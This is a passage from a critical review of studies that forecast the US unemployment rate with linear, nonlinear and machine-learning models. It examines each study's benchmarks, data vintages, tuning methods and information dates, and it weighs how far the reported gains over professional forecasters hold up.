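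Even so, the two equations differ less than the asymmetry of the cycle might suggest. The TAR projects that 62% of the monthly fall will continue after six months of steady decline, and that 52% of the monthly rise will continue after six months of steady, rapid increases. The shocks are somewhat larger after a rise, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points compared with 0.15. The equation for rising unemployment is estimated from only 22% of the months, about 160, and the standard errors of its coefficients are up to twice as large as those in the other equation.

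### Recessions and expansions

The best-known early test of these models is by Montgomery, Zarnowitz, Tsay and Tiao (1998). They fitted the models to quarterly data from 1948 to the middle of 1968, then forecast one to five quarters ahead until the third quarter of 1993, a period with five recessions. Golan and Perloff (2002) reprinted the errors in *Superior Forecasts of the U.S. Unemployment Rate Using a Nonparametric Method*. The table gives them as RMSE ratios against an AR(1) in changes.

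| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | 5 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold autoregression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Markov-switching model | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Linear model with seasonal terms | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Monthly linear model | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Monthly linear model, first month of the quarter known | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
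| Professional forecasters (median) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The TAR beat the AR(1) by 2 to 7%, but so did a linear model with seasonal terms. The Markov-switching model, which treats the phase of the cycle as hidden and estimates its probability, forecast less accurately than the AR(1) at every horizon.

Montgomery and his co-authors found the nonlinear models more useful in contractions. Xiao and colleagues put the reduction in forecast errors at up to 28%. If that figure refers to squared errors, the RMSE fell by about 15%. But over the whole test period the TAR was no more accurate than the seasonal linear model, so any advantage over that model in contractions must have come with larger errors in expansions. A forecaster would need to know which phase the economy was in to benefit, and this is often unclear at the time. For example, the committee that dates US recessions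 did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier.

In *Forecasting Asymmetric Unemployment Rates*, Rothman (1998) compared six nonlinear models with a linear one on quarterly US data. Several forecast better than the linear model, but the results depended on whether the series was first transformed to make it stationary.

Xiao and colleagues retested the TAR on monthly data from January 1990 to December 2019, refitting it every month. The TAR's RMSE for the next month's change in unemployment was 0.93 times the random walk's, and a seasonal linear model's RMSE was 0.89 times the random walk's. They describe this as support for the 1998 result, which is fair with the random walk as the benchmark. But the linear model had smaller squared errors than the TAR at all eight horizons they report, from one month to twelve.

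The retest also gives little evidence that the TAR is most useful in recessions. In one-month-ahead forecasts, the TAR beat the linear model in only two of the six five-year periods, 1995–99 and 2015–19, neither of which contained a recession. In 2005–09, which included the financial crisis, its RMSE was 3% higher than the linear model's. Part of the linear model's advantage may come from its 12-month terms, which can pick up patterns that seasonal adjustment leaves behind. A forecaster at the time would have seen the first published figures, whose seasonal adjustment could not use data from later years.

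Golan and Perloff reported far larger gains from a different nonlinear method. They treated the latest four quarterly rates as a point in four-dimensional space, found past points that surrounded it, and averaged what happened next, giving closer points more weight. On the test period used in 1998, the method's RMSE was half that of the AR(1) in changes one quarter ahead and 23% lower five quarters ahead.

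However, they picked four quarters because that choice gave the smallest one-quarter error in the test itself. The mean squared error was 0.02 with four quarters, 0.08 with three and 0.05 with five. With three quarters, the method would have been about as accurate as the AR(1).

Their monthly version was just as sensitive to the length of history used. With eight months, its RMSE was 0.53 to 0.69 times that of the random walk at the first five horizons. With seven months, the ratios were 0.86 to 1.09, worse than a linear model at all five. Gains from a real pattern in unemployment should not almost disappear when the method uses one month less, so much of the reported improvement probably comes from choosing the length of history on the test data.

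### Neural networks in the 1990s

Swanson and White (1995) ran a much stricter test of neural networks in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, which was published in a journal in 1997. They collected the first published values of nine economic series from every monthly issue of the *Survey of Current Business* from 1960 to 1993, so later revisions could not affect the models' inputs.

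Their network combined a linear equation with up to five hidden units, the nonlinear units between the inputs and the forecast. Every quarter, the procedure first selected the linear predictors, then added hidden units one at a time for as long as this improved the Schwarz criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes each extra coefficient. If adding a hidden unit didn't improve the criterion, the network could remain linear.

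Swanson and White's neural network used no hidden units in any of its forecasts of unemployment one quarter ahead from mid-1982 to 1993. Its RMSE was therefore the same as that of a linear model whose predictors they reselected each quarter. Both models' RMSEs were 0.98 times that of the random walk. A linear model with a fixed set of predictors did better, with a ratio of 0.93.

About ten of the network's 45 one-year-ahead forecasts (22%) used hidden units. The network's RMSE ratio was 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the reselected linear model and 0.77 for the fixed one. The ten or so nonlinear forecasts raised the average squared error over the whole test by 9%.

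Swanson and White found little evidence across the nine series that explicit nonlinearity helped. Reselecting the predictors each quarter seemed more promising, though it did not help for unemployment either. They also found that the model with the best fit by the Schwarz criterion often did not forecast best. A companion article, *Forecasting economic time series using flexible versus fixed specification* (1997), concluded that flexible models, including linear models and networks, were a useful alternative for the same kind of forecasts.

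A much broader comparison by Stock and Watson, *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, applied 49 methods to 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996 at three forecast horizons. The methods included neural networks and smooth-transition autoregressions, which move gradually between two equations instead of switching at a threshold. The best single method was an autoregression with a preliminary test of whether to model the level of the series or its changes. Combining its forecasts with those from other methods could improve accuracy. This ranking is based on an average over many series, so a nonlinear method could still have been best for unemployment.

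By the end of the decade, forecasters had little reason to replace linear models, except perhaps during recessions. But these tests were poorly suited to detecting nonlinearity. Swanson and White fitted their networks to at most 76 quarters of data, too few to estimate many nonlinear terms, and used at most three series at a time. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues later made a stronger case for nonlinear methods, using many more predictors and a longer monthly sample.

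### Professional forecasters and the information date

The later studies compared their models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Forecasters predict unemployment for the current and following quarters. The usual benchmark is the median reply, which tends to be more accurate than a typical individual forecast. According to Swanson and White, the questionnaires go out near the start of the quarter and come back shortly after its middle. A forecaster replying in mid-February knows the unemployment rate for January but not for February or March.

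A fair comparison between a model and the SPF has to use data up to the same date for both. The 1998 results from Montgomery and his co-authors show how much this matters. They ran the same monthly linear model with and without data for the first month of the quarter. Including that month lowered the model's RMSE by 45% for the current quarter, 21% for the next one, and 13%, 10% and 6% for the three after that. With that month included, the model was more accurate than the SPF for the current quarter but less accurate at all longer horizons.

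Swanson and White's comparison with the SPF has a similar problem. One quarter ahead, the random walk's RMSE was 13% lower than the SPF's, but the random walk started from the average rate for the entire current quarter, while the forecasters had to reply around the middle of it. One year ahead, where the extra months matter less, the SPF's RMSE was 10% lower than the random walk's. The linear models were still better than both. Swanson and White thought their design favoured the SPF because its participants could use any information they liked. That may be true for other series, but for unemployment, data for the missing months are probably more valuable than that freedom.

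### The Kansas City Fed's neural networks

Cook and Smalter Hall (2017), in *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks*, reported that one of their networks beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) at every horizon up to a year. The inputs were the latest 36 monthly unemployment rates, the changes between them, and the changes in those changes. They trained the networks on data from 1963 to 1996 and tested them on data from 1997 to 2015.

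They tried four network designs. A fully connected network passes all the inputs through several layers of units. A convolutional network slides small filters along the series to find shapes, such as a U. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes the months in order and carries forward a summary of what came before. The encoder-decoder uses one LSTM to summarise the past and a second to extend the forecast step by step to the chosen horizon. Because training is partly random, they trained each network 30 times. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

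| Forecast | Current quarter | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 0.044 | 0.184 | 0.305 | 0.461 | 0.620 |
| Fully connected | 0.076 | 0.253 | 0.441 | 0.638 | 0.870 |
| LSTM | 0.104 | 0.273 | 0.473 | 0.748 | 1.017 |
| Convolutional | 0.134 | 0.257 | 0.483 | 0.804 | 1.116 |
| Direct autoregression | 0.117 | 0.328 | 0.493 | 0.658 | 0.907 |
| Average SPF participant | 0.135 | 0.271 | 0.412 | 0.568 | 0.720 |
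| SPF median | 0.101 | 0.231 | 0.357 | 0.503 | 0.630 |

The other three networks were less accurate than the SPF median at horizons of three months or more. The encoder-decoder's advantage over the median was 56% for the current quarter but only 2% at 12 months. This pattern would arise if the network had more recent unemployment data than the forecasters, since such data is most useful at short horizons. Cook and Smalter Hall matched the survey's horizons, but they do not state the last month of data in the networks' inputs.

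The size of the current-quarter error also suggests that the network had later data. Unemployment moved by 0.113 points in an average month between 1990 and 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. A forecaster who knows two of a quarter's three monthly rates, and assumes no change in the third, will miss the quarterly average by a third of that, or about 0.04 points. With only the first month's rate, the typical miss is about 0.08. The encoder-decoder's error of 0.044 is close to the two-month figure, while the SPF median's error of 0.101 is nearer the one-month figure.

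The networks also used the latest revised unemployment rates, while the survey's participants had only the original figures. Cook and Smalter Hall considered the effect negligible because the revised figures differ from the original ones by only 0.09 points on average. But that difference is twice the encoder-decoder's current-quarter error and larger than its lead over the survey at every horizon. Revisions matter much less when comparing two models that use the same data, but Cook and Smalter Hall took the direct autoregression's errors from the SPF's published statistics and did not rerun it on the networks' data.

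The encoder-decoder came first at every horizon, so choosing the best of four networks on the test period is a smaller concern here. The validation data, which were every tenth month from the training years, are a weaker part of the design. Each validation month shared 35 of its 36 past rates with the months next to it, so a network that had memorised the training data could still have done well in validation. This overlap could have led to poor choices of settings, but it did not leak information from the test years.

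The encoder-decoder's results varied very little across the 30 training runs, with standard deviations of less than 0.01 points. These measure only the randomness of training, not how well the network would do in other years, and the test covers just two recessions. Cook and Smalter Hall report no test of whether the network's lead over the survey is significant.

They also argue that the encoder-decoder reacted faster to the 2007–09 recession. Unemployment was lowest in the first quarter of 2007. The network's smoothed 12-month forecasts were lowest in the first quarter of 2008, and the survey's in the third. But a no-change forecast made 12 months ahead always turns exactly a year late, so it would have reached its low in the same quarter as the network's. The network did better in the recovery. Unemployment peaked in the first quarter of 2010, the network's 12-month forecasts peaked one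 quarter later, and the survey's peaked three quarters later.

### The elastic net and FRED-MD

Smalter Hall (2018), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Macroeconomic Forecasting*, used a simpler model (an elastic net) and much more data (138 series from FRED-MD). Smalter Hall first trained it on data from March 1959 to June 1988, then refitted it each month and tested it until April 2017. The benchmarks were a random walk, an autoregression in changes with up to six lags, and the consensus from Blue Chip, a monthly survey of professional forecasters. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points.

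| Forecast | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Blue Chip | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.92 | – |
| Autoregression | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| Random walk | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.91 |

The elastic net seems to have halved the random walk's error at three months, but the random walk's figures are too high. A no-change forecast's average error equals the average change in the unemployment rate. The rate moved by an average of 0.113 points a month, so its average change over three months could be at most 0.34 points, and must be lower because moves often cancel out. The table gives 0.35. A no-change forecast made three months ahead should also reach its highs and lows exactly three months late, but Smalter Hall reports an average gap of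 6.2 months. The article describes a random-walk forecast as today's rate plus a random shock. If the forecasts included simulated shocks, that could explain both discrepancies and would make the benchmark much too easy to beat.

The elastic net's errors were 26 to 29% smaller than those of the autoregression, the more informative benchmark, at horizons of 3 to 12 months. The elastic net's largest coefficient was on the current unemployment rate, 0.87 at three months and 0.59 at twelve. Other important predictors were weekly hours in manufacturing, the gap between Treasury bill rates and the federal funds rate, and housing permits. Since the elastic net is linear, any real gain came from the extra data and the penalties, not from nonlinearity.

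Some of that gain probably came from better data than forecasters had at the time. Smalter Hall used revised figures, which overstate the accuracy of a model with many predictors more than that of an autoregression, and acknowledged that the Blue Chip forecasters did not have these figures. Smalter Hall also did not mention publication delays, although many FRED-MD series for a given month come out well after the unemployment rate. The elastic net's advantage over Blue Chip shrank from 35% at three months to 11% at twelve and 4% at eighteen, much as the encoder-decoder's advantage over the SPF did.

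Smalter Hall reports very small p-values for most of these differences, but they come from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of errors have the same distribution, not whether one forecast is more accurate. The test also treats the errors as independent, although the forecasts overlap. At nine months, the p-value was 0.171 against the random walk, whose errors were almost twice as large as the elastic net's, and 0.000 against Blue Chip, whose errors were much closer in size to the elastic net's. A Diebold-Mariano test adjusted for overlap would have been more suitable.

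The elastic net also timed turning points better. At the three-month horizon, its highs and lows were off by 0.6 months on average, compared with 4.0 for the autoregression and 4.2 for Blue Chip. These averages seem to cover only five turning points, since all are multiples of 0.2. Smalter Hall found each turning point by smoothing the forecasts with a centred three-month average and picking the highest or lowest month of the cycle. A forecaster could do this only in hindsight, because a lower forecast could still follow any apparent low.

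### Kreiner and Duca's comparison since 2001

Kreiner (2019), in *Can Machine Learning on Economic Data Better Forecast the Unemployment Rate?*, used a lasso regression and a neural network to forecast quarterly unemployment one year ahead. Both selected their predictors from FRED. Kreiner trained them on data from 1970 to 2000 and tested them from 2001 to 2018, adding new data each quarter. The network was the most accurate, and the lasso also beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), but by a smaller margin. A short article with the same title by Kreiner and Duca (2020) reports that the network has outperformed the SPF and other models since 2001. The network's inputs included four observations of each variable, spread over the preceding year.

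The naive benchmark in Kreiner's thesis, which added the past year's change in unemployment to the current rate, was very weak. In October 2009 the rate was 10.0%, up from 6.5% a year earlier, so this benchmark would have forecast 13.5% for October 2010, when the actual rate was 9.4%. A random walk would have missed by 0.6 percentage points instead of 4.1.

The SPF is a much stronger benchmark, but Kreiner and Duca probably chose the network's design using the same years on which they compared it with the survey. They report in their notes that the RMSE of the one- and two-quarter forecasts was lowest with a training window that kept all past data, three hidden layers and a logistic (S-shaped) activation function, so they must have compared the forecast errors of several designs. In the thesis, Kreiner also tried two kinds of training window and reported that one of them forecast best. Some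 of the network's lead over the survey may therefore be luck, and measuring how much would require forecasts for later years.

As in the Kansas City trials, the network probably used revised data, since FRED normally supplies the latest figures. The test is also short. Its 72 quarterly forecasts, each made a year ahead, cover only 18 separate years and two recessions, and the unemployment of 2008 to 2010 dominates the errors of almost any model. When Kreiner removed one category of data at a time, the forecasts worsened most without the international series. This might reflect a lasting relation between those series and unemployment, or only that the largest recession in the test was part of a global crisis.

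No published study seems to have repeated any of the three tests with vintage data and a common information date. Cook and Smalter Hall posted their code, but according to the Kansas City Fed's page, it needs changes and additional data to run. All three tests ended before the pandemic. A fair comparison with the SPF is possible. In *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, Barnichon and Nekarda (2012) had already beaten it in real time with a model based on worker flows.

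## A comparison of 46 models on 38 years of data

Most of the tests since 2017 changed several things at once. Smalter Hall's elastic net, for example, used more data than the autoregression and penalized its coefficients, and Kreiner's network also added a nonlinear form. In a study published in final form in 2022, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues built 46 models, many of which differ in only one feature, to separate the effects of these changes. They tested all the models on the same months. For unemployment, extra data were enough to produce the gains a few months ahead, while nonlinear methods helped a lot nine or more months ahead.

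### One feature at a time

The study used 134 monthly FRED-MD series from January 1960 to December 2017. The models forecast unemployment, industrial production, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. The test used an expanding window and covered January 1980 to December 2017, or 456 months at each horizon. The 46 models produced 524,400 forecasts in total.

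For unemployment, the target is the average monthly change over the horizon:

(uₜ₊ₕ − uₜ)/h

A forecaster knows uₜ, so a forecast of this average also gives a forecast of the future rate. A forecast of zero is equivalent to the random-walk forecast. Dividing by h scales every model's errors equally, so it doesn't change the RMSE ratios.

The benchmark is a linear AR in changes, with the number of lags chosen by the Schwarz criterion. Its errors in the study appear to be annual rates. Converted to errors in the unemployment rate itself, they give an RMSE of 0.16 percentage points at one month, 0.30 at three, 0.76 at nine, 1.01 at twelve and 1.74 at twenty-four.

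Fourteen of the models use only past changes in unemployment. The other 32 also use the FRED-MD series, in most cases after condensing them into factors. The basic linear factor model is

(uₜ₊ₕ − uₜ)/h = c + Σρⱼ Δuₜ₋ⱼ + Σβⱼ Fₜ₋ⱼ + eₜ₊ₕ

where F holds the factors. A nonlinear factor model gives the same kinds of inputs to a random forest or a kernel ridge regression. Comparing it with the linear factor model therefore measures the effect of nonlinearity, and comparing a model that has factors with one that has only the lags measures the effect of added data. The remaining models replace the factors with a lasso, ridge or elastic-net penalty, choose their settings in a different way, or minimise something other than squared error.

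### The regression behind the comparison

To measure the effect of a feature, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues first turned every squared error into a kind of R-squared:

R²ₜₕᵥₘ = 1 − e²ₜₕᵥₘ / s²ᵥₕ

Here e is the error of model m for variable v at horizon h in month t, and s² is the variance of that target over the test period. They then took the models that differ only in feature f and estimated

R²ₜₕᵥₘ = αDₘ + φₜᵥₕ + error

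where D is 1 for models that have the feature and 0 for the others. The term φ is a separate constant for each combination of month, variable and horizon. It absorbs how hard each outcome was to predict, so that α compares models only on the same outcome.

Suppose in one month a linear model's squared error is 1.2, a forest's is 0.9, and the target's variance is 1.5. Their R² values are 0.2 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. The coefficient α is the average of such differences over all months, variables and horizons in the regression. With only two models and one target, testing whether α is zero amounts to a Diebold-Mariano test, provided the standard errors allow for overlapping forecasts.

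Across the five variables, nonlinearity improved forecasts more than any other feature, raising R² by up to 23 percentage points. The benefits of nonlinearity and of added data both tended to grow with the forecast horizon. The result for nonlinearity contradicted the older literature, including Stock and Watson's comparison of 49 methods, which had found little use for nonlinear models. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the difference to better regularisation.

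### Results for unemployment

The table shows the ratio of each model's RMSE to the AR's for seven of the models. The linear factor model uses the Schwarz criterion to choose its lags and factors. The others use K-fold cross-validation, a tuning method described below.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, own lags only | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 1.006 | 0.990 |
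| Kernel ridge, own lags only | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.869 | 0.852 |
| Linear factor model | 0.937 | 0.893 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.875 |
| Random forest on factors | 0.932 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.785 |
| Kernel ridge on factors | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.795 |
| Lasso on all series | 0.971 | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| Ridge on all series | 1.246 | 0.994 | 1.062 | 1.077 | 1.018 |

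At one and three months, the linear factor model is about as accurate as the nonlinear factor models, but from nine months onwards the nonlinear ones are clearly better. At 12 months, for example, replacing the linear equation with a forest lowers the ratio from 0.939 to 0.854.

The study has two nonlinear methods that use factors, each tuned in two ways, and four versions of the plain linear factor model. At 9, 12 and 24 months, the least accurate nonlinear version still beats the most accurate linear one, so the nonlinear advantage at these horizons does not depend on picking a lucky model. At three months, all four nonlinear versions are less accurate than the linear average.

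Kernel ridge regression does well both with and without the factors, so we can use it to separate the two sources of improvement. The next table starts from an AR tuned by K-fold cross-validation and adds factors, the kernel, or both. The entries are reductions in mean squared error, as a percentage of the benchmark's.

| Change to the AR | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
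| Add factors | 11 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Add the kernel | 10 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Add both | 11 | 15 | 29 | 30 | 35 |

At short horizons, using either the kernel or the factors reduces the squared error by 10 to 17%, and using both reduces it no further. At nine months and beyond, the kernel reduces the error about twice as much as the factors do, and the combined reduction is nearly the sum of the two. The ridge penalty inside the kernel method does not explain the kernel's gains, because an AR with only a ridge penalty stays within 2% of the benchmark's RMSE at every horizon.

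With only unemployment's own lags, the random forest barely improves on the AR, and at 12 months it is slightly worse. Two flexible methods with similar inputs differ by 14 percentage points at that horizon, so "nonlinearity" is too broad an explanation for the gains. In Gogas's test, which included April 2020 and predicted levels, a forest using only past unemployment rates beat the random walk by 16% at 12 months. Here, over 38 years without a pandemic and with changes as the target, nearly all of the forest's advantage came from the factors. The tests use different benchmarks, but together they support the view that Gogas's forest gained from being unable to follow the rate up to 14.8%.

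### Recessions and expansions

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also report errors for recession months, which make up about 56 of the 456 test months according to the official recession dates. The expansion rows below estimate each model's error in the other 400 months from these figures and the overall errors. They have only two decimals because they are approximate.

| Model and period | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
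|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear factor model, recessions | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| Linear factor model, expansions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Random forest on factors, recessions | 0.749 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| Random forest on factors, expansions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Kernel ridge on own lags, recessions | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.788 | 0.798 | 0.908 |
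| Kernel ridge on own lags, expansions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

One month ahead, the linear factor model's error is 31% smaller than the AR's in recessions and about 1% smaller otherwise. Almost nine-tenths of the total gain comes from recessions, which make up an eighth of the months. A forecaster would not need to recognise a recession to benefit, because at this horizon the factor model is no less accurate than the AR outside recessions.

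The recession figures also qualify the finding that a kernel can substitute for the factors at short horizons. Kernel ridge on own lags matches the factor model on average, but its advantage is spread more evenly over time. In recessions its one-month ratio is 0.847, against 0.690 for the linear factor model. Orders, hours and housing permits evidently contained information about downturns that past unemployment did not.

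At 9 and 12 months, the linear factor model is slightly worse than the AR in expansions, perhaps because it responds to weak data that no downturn follows. The forest uses the same factors but improves on the AR by 4 to 8%. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues likewise found, for all five variables together, that nonlinearity is even more valuable in expansions than in recessions. These results don't fit the usual argument that flexible methods are useful because they detect recessions.

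### When nonlinearity helps most

To learn which conditions favour nonlinear methods, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues let the effect of nonlinearity vary with eight indicators measured at the time of the forecast, including an index of macroeconomic uncertainty. In models with factors, nonlinearity raises R² by 13 percentage points under average conditions, and each standard deviation of extra uncertainty adds 35 points. Tight credit and falling house prices also increase the benefit. In the last 20 years of the test, credit conditions have a larger effect (20 points) than uncertainty (10 points).

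Taken literally, these coefficients mean that nonlinear methods make forecasts worse in calm periods. When uncertainty is one standard deviation below its mean, the predicted effect is 13 − 35 = −22 points. That seems to contradict the finding that nonlinearity helps more in expansions.

The two findings can both be true because they use different dates. The study classifies recessions by the month being forecast but measures uncertainty in the month the forecast is made. A 12-month forecast made in early 2009 therefore counts as uncertain, because the financial crisis was still under way, but its target month falls in an expansion, because the recession ended in June 2009. After unemployment has soared, a linear model is likely to project further increases, whereas a forest can average what happened at similar points in 1975 and 1982. If this explanation is right, nonlinear methods are most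 useful for judging how a recession will end.

The evidence for this is limited because uncertainty was very high in only a few episodes, mainly the early 1980s and 2008–09, even though the regressions have between 68,400 and 228,000 observations. The results also pool five variables, so they may not describe unemployment well.

### K-fold against time-ordered tuning

A model's settings, such as the strength of its penalty, affect its accuracy as much as its form does. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared two cross-validation methods for choosing these settings, which they updated every two years. Time-ordered tuning fits the model with each candidate setting on the first 75% of the training data and scores it on the last 25%. K-fold cross-validation divides the training data into five parts and scores the model on each part after fitting it to the other four.

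K-fold cross-validation looks like the wrong way to choose model settings in theory. It fits models on months that come after the ones it scores, and it is valid only if a model's errors are uncorrelated over time. The errors of direct 12-month forecasts are correlated because the forecast periods overlap. These problems affect only the choice of settings, and they can't inflate the reported accuracy because the test months aren't used to make that choice.

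K-fold nevertheless did at least as well as time-ordered tuning for almost every variable and horizon. Among linear models, compared with the Schwarz criterion, K-fold lowered R² by an average of 0.04 percentage points and time-ordered tuning lowered it by 1.35, each with a standard error of 0.80. The ordinary formula gives identical standard errors in a balanced comparison, so these probably ignore the overlap between forecasts, and even the larger difference is uncertain.

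For unemployment, the choice between K-fold and time-ordered tuning made a large difference in one case, kernel ridge on own lags. Its three-month error relative to the AR was 0.910 with K-fold and 1.040 with time-ordered tuning. In recessions the figures were 0.838 and 1.116, so the tuning method determined whether it was much better or much worse than the AR. For forests on factors, time-ordered tuning was slightly better at long horizons, with a ratio of 0.763 instead of 0.785 at 24 months.

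Time-ordered tuning did worst in recessions, probably because it tested settings on so few of them. At the start of 2008, the training data went back 48 years, but time-ordered tuning scored settings only on the last quarter of that period, 1996 to 2007. The only recession in those years was the mild one of 2001, so settings that worked well then were a poor guide to 2008. K-fold tuning also scored settings on the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s.

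### Factors against penalties

None of the penalties reliably improved on factors as a way to condense the 134 series. On average over the five variables they were at best equally good, and in some cases they lowered R² by up to 20 percentage points. For unemployment, the lasso on all series did better than the linear factor model at 9 and 12 months and worse at the other horizons. Ridge regression on all series had an unemployment RMSE 25% above the AR's at one month, which shows that many small, badly estimated coefficients can make a forecast much less accurate.

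The lasso row is a useful check on Smalter Hall, whose elastic net on FRED-MD had errors 26 to 29% smaller than an autoregression's at 3 to 12 months. In the 46-model study, the elastic net tuned by K-fold has the same errors as the lasso, so the tuning seems to have chosen a pure lasso every time. Those errors are only 8 to 13% smaller than the autoregression's at 3, 9 and 12 months. Smalter Hall used absolute errors and a test period that began in 1988, which may explain part of the gap, as could a weaker benchmark.

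The last feature was the loss that a model minimises when it is fitted. Support vector regression ignores small errors and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size instead of their square. Some support vector models did well, and a linear one on factors had the lowest three-month ratio of all 46 models, 0.873. On average, though, the change of loss made forecasts worse, mostly in recessions, when errors are large and this loss gives them less weight. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that support vector methods owe their good reputation to the kernel usually used with them.

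### How far to trust the gains

Diebold-Mariano tests support the main results. At every horizon, kernel ridge on own lags beats the AR at the 1% level, and the forest on factors beats it at the 5% level or better. The linear factor model's advantage over the AR is not significant at 9 and 12 months, but the ordinary test is biased against finding an improvement in this case because the AR is a special case of the factor model.

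The study used revised data, which favour the models with factors over the AR. This makes the factor model's large gains in recessions the most doubtful, because first estimates can miss the start of a downturn. The study also doesn't mention shifting the series to match their publication dates.

Kernel ridge on own lags avoids both problems because it uses only past unemployment. But when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated the analysis with absolute instead of squared errors, the advantage of nonlinear methods without extra data was no longer robust, so kernel ridge's gains may come from avoiding a few very large misses. Nonlinear methods with factors kept their advantage, and they also had a smaller one on Canadian data. The advantage remained when boosted trees and small neural networks replaced the forest and the kernel, although forecasts of real activity then improved by less than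 before.

The results include no random-walk forecast, so the ratios don't measure how the models compare with a forecast of no change. Choosing the best of 46 models at each horizon would also overstate what a forecaster could have achieved. The lowest ratios at the five horizons, 0.907, 0.873, 0.827, 0.813 and 0.763, come from five different models. The 456 months contain only 19 separate two-year periods and five recessions, all before the pandemic.

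### LGB+ and the years since 2007

Forests and other tree methods approximate a straight line with a series of steps, which wastes data when the true relation is simple. In *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Marcellino, Stevanovic and Goulet Coulombe studied UK data and considered nonlinear methods promising for the pandemic, but noted that trees need a linear component to extrapolate.

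Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, built such a component into gradient boosting. Ordinary boosting adds a tree at every step. LGB+ instead fits two candidates to a random part of the data:

new forecast = old forecast + η × (small tree)

new forecast = old forecast + η × (a + b·xₖ)

Here η is a small step size and xₖ is the predictor in a random subset that is most correlated with the remaining errors. The algorithm scores both candidates on the data left out of that step and keeps the better one. A version that needs less computation alternates between several trees and one linear term on a fixed schedule. In either version, the forecast is the sum of a linear part and a tree part, so a researcher can see how much each contributes.

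In Goulet Coulombe's simulations, tree-based models predicted less accurately than least squares when the true relation was linear. With 250 noisy observations, least squares reached an out-of-sample R² of 0.32, compared with 0.27 for LGB+, 0.25 for a forest and 0.22 for ordinary boosting. This may be why the forest in the 46-model study gained so little from unemployment's own lags, whose effects are mostly linear.

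The main test used quarterly US data to forecast one, two and four quarters ahead. Goulet Coulombe delayed 37 slowly published series by a quarter but otherwise appears to have used revised figures. The table gives each model's RMSE divided by that of an autoregression with four lags, first for the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019 and then for 2022 to early 2025. TabPFN is a model pretrained on artificial datasets.

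| Method | 2007–19: 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 2022–25: 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGB+ | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| LGB+, alternating version | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Ordinary boosting | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.51 | 2.91 | 1.46 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.45 |
| Kernel ridge | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 3.11 | 2.56 | 2.00 |
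| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| TabPFN | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

Before the pandemic, LGB+ lowered the RMSE of one-quarter-ahead forecasts by a third, more than twice the reduction from ordinary boosting with the same data. Most of the one-quarter forecast came from its linear part. Past unemployment was the most important predictor and contributed through both parts, while new claims for unemployment benefits and a survey of banks' willingness to lend contributed almost entirely through the linear part. This fits the earlier finding that extra data matter more than nonlinearity at short horizons. Two quarters ahead, financial indicators such as credit spreads and share prices became more important.

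Each forecast of the alternating version is also a weighted sum of past outcomes, so Goulet Coulombe could trace which past episodes it relied on. For the second quarter of 2009, this version predicted a rise of 0.98 points, and the actual rise was 1.03. The largest weight, 0.35, went to the four quarters just before, mostly through the linear part. The next largest, 0.24, went to the recession of 1974–75. Much of the forecast's accuracy therefore came from momentum, which an AR also captures, combined with data on one comparable slump.

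The size of the gain should be treated with some caution because the earlier period has only 51 quarters and one recession. The summary table also omits the linear factor model and the ridge regression that Goulet Coulombe estimated, so it doesn't show whether a linear equation with jobless claims would have done as well as LGB+. The professional forecasters may have done poorly at one quarter ahead because their forecasts used information from an earlier date, as in Swanson and White's test.

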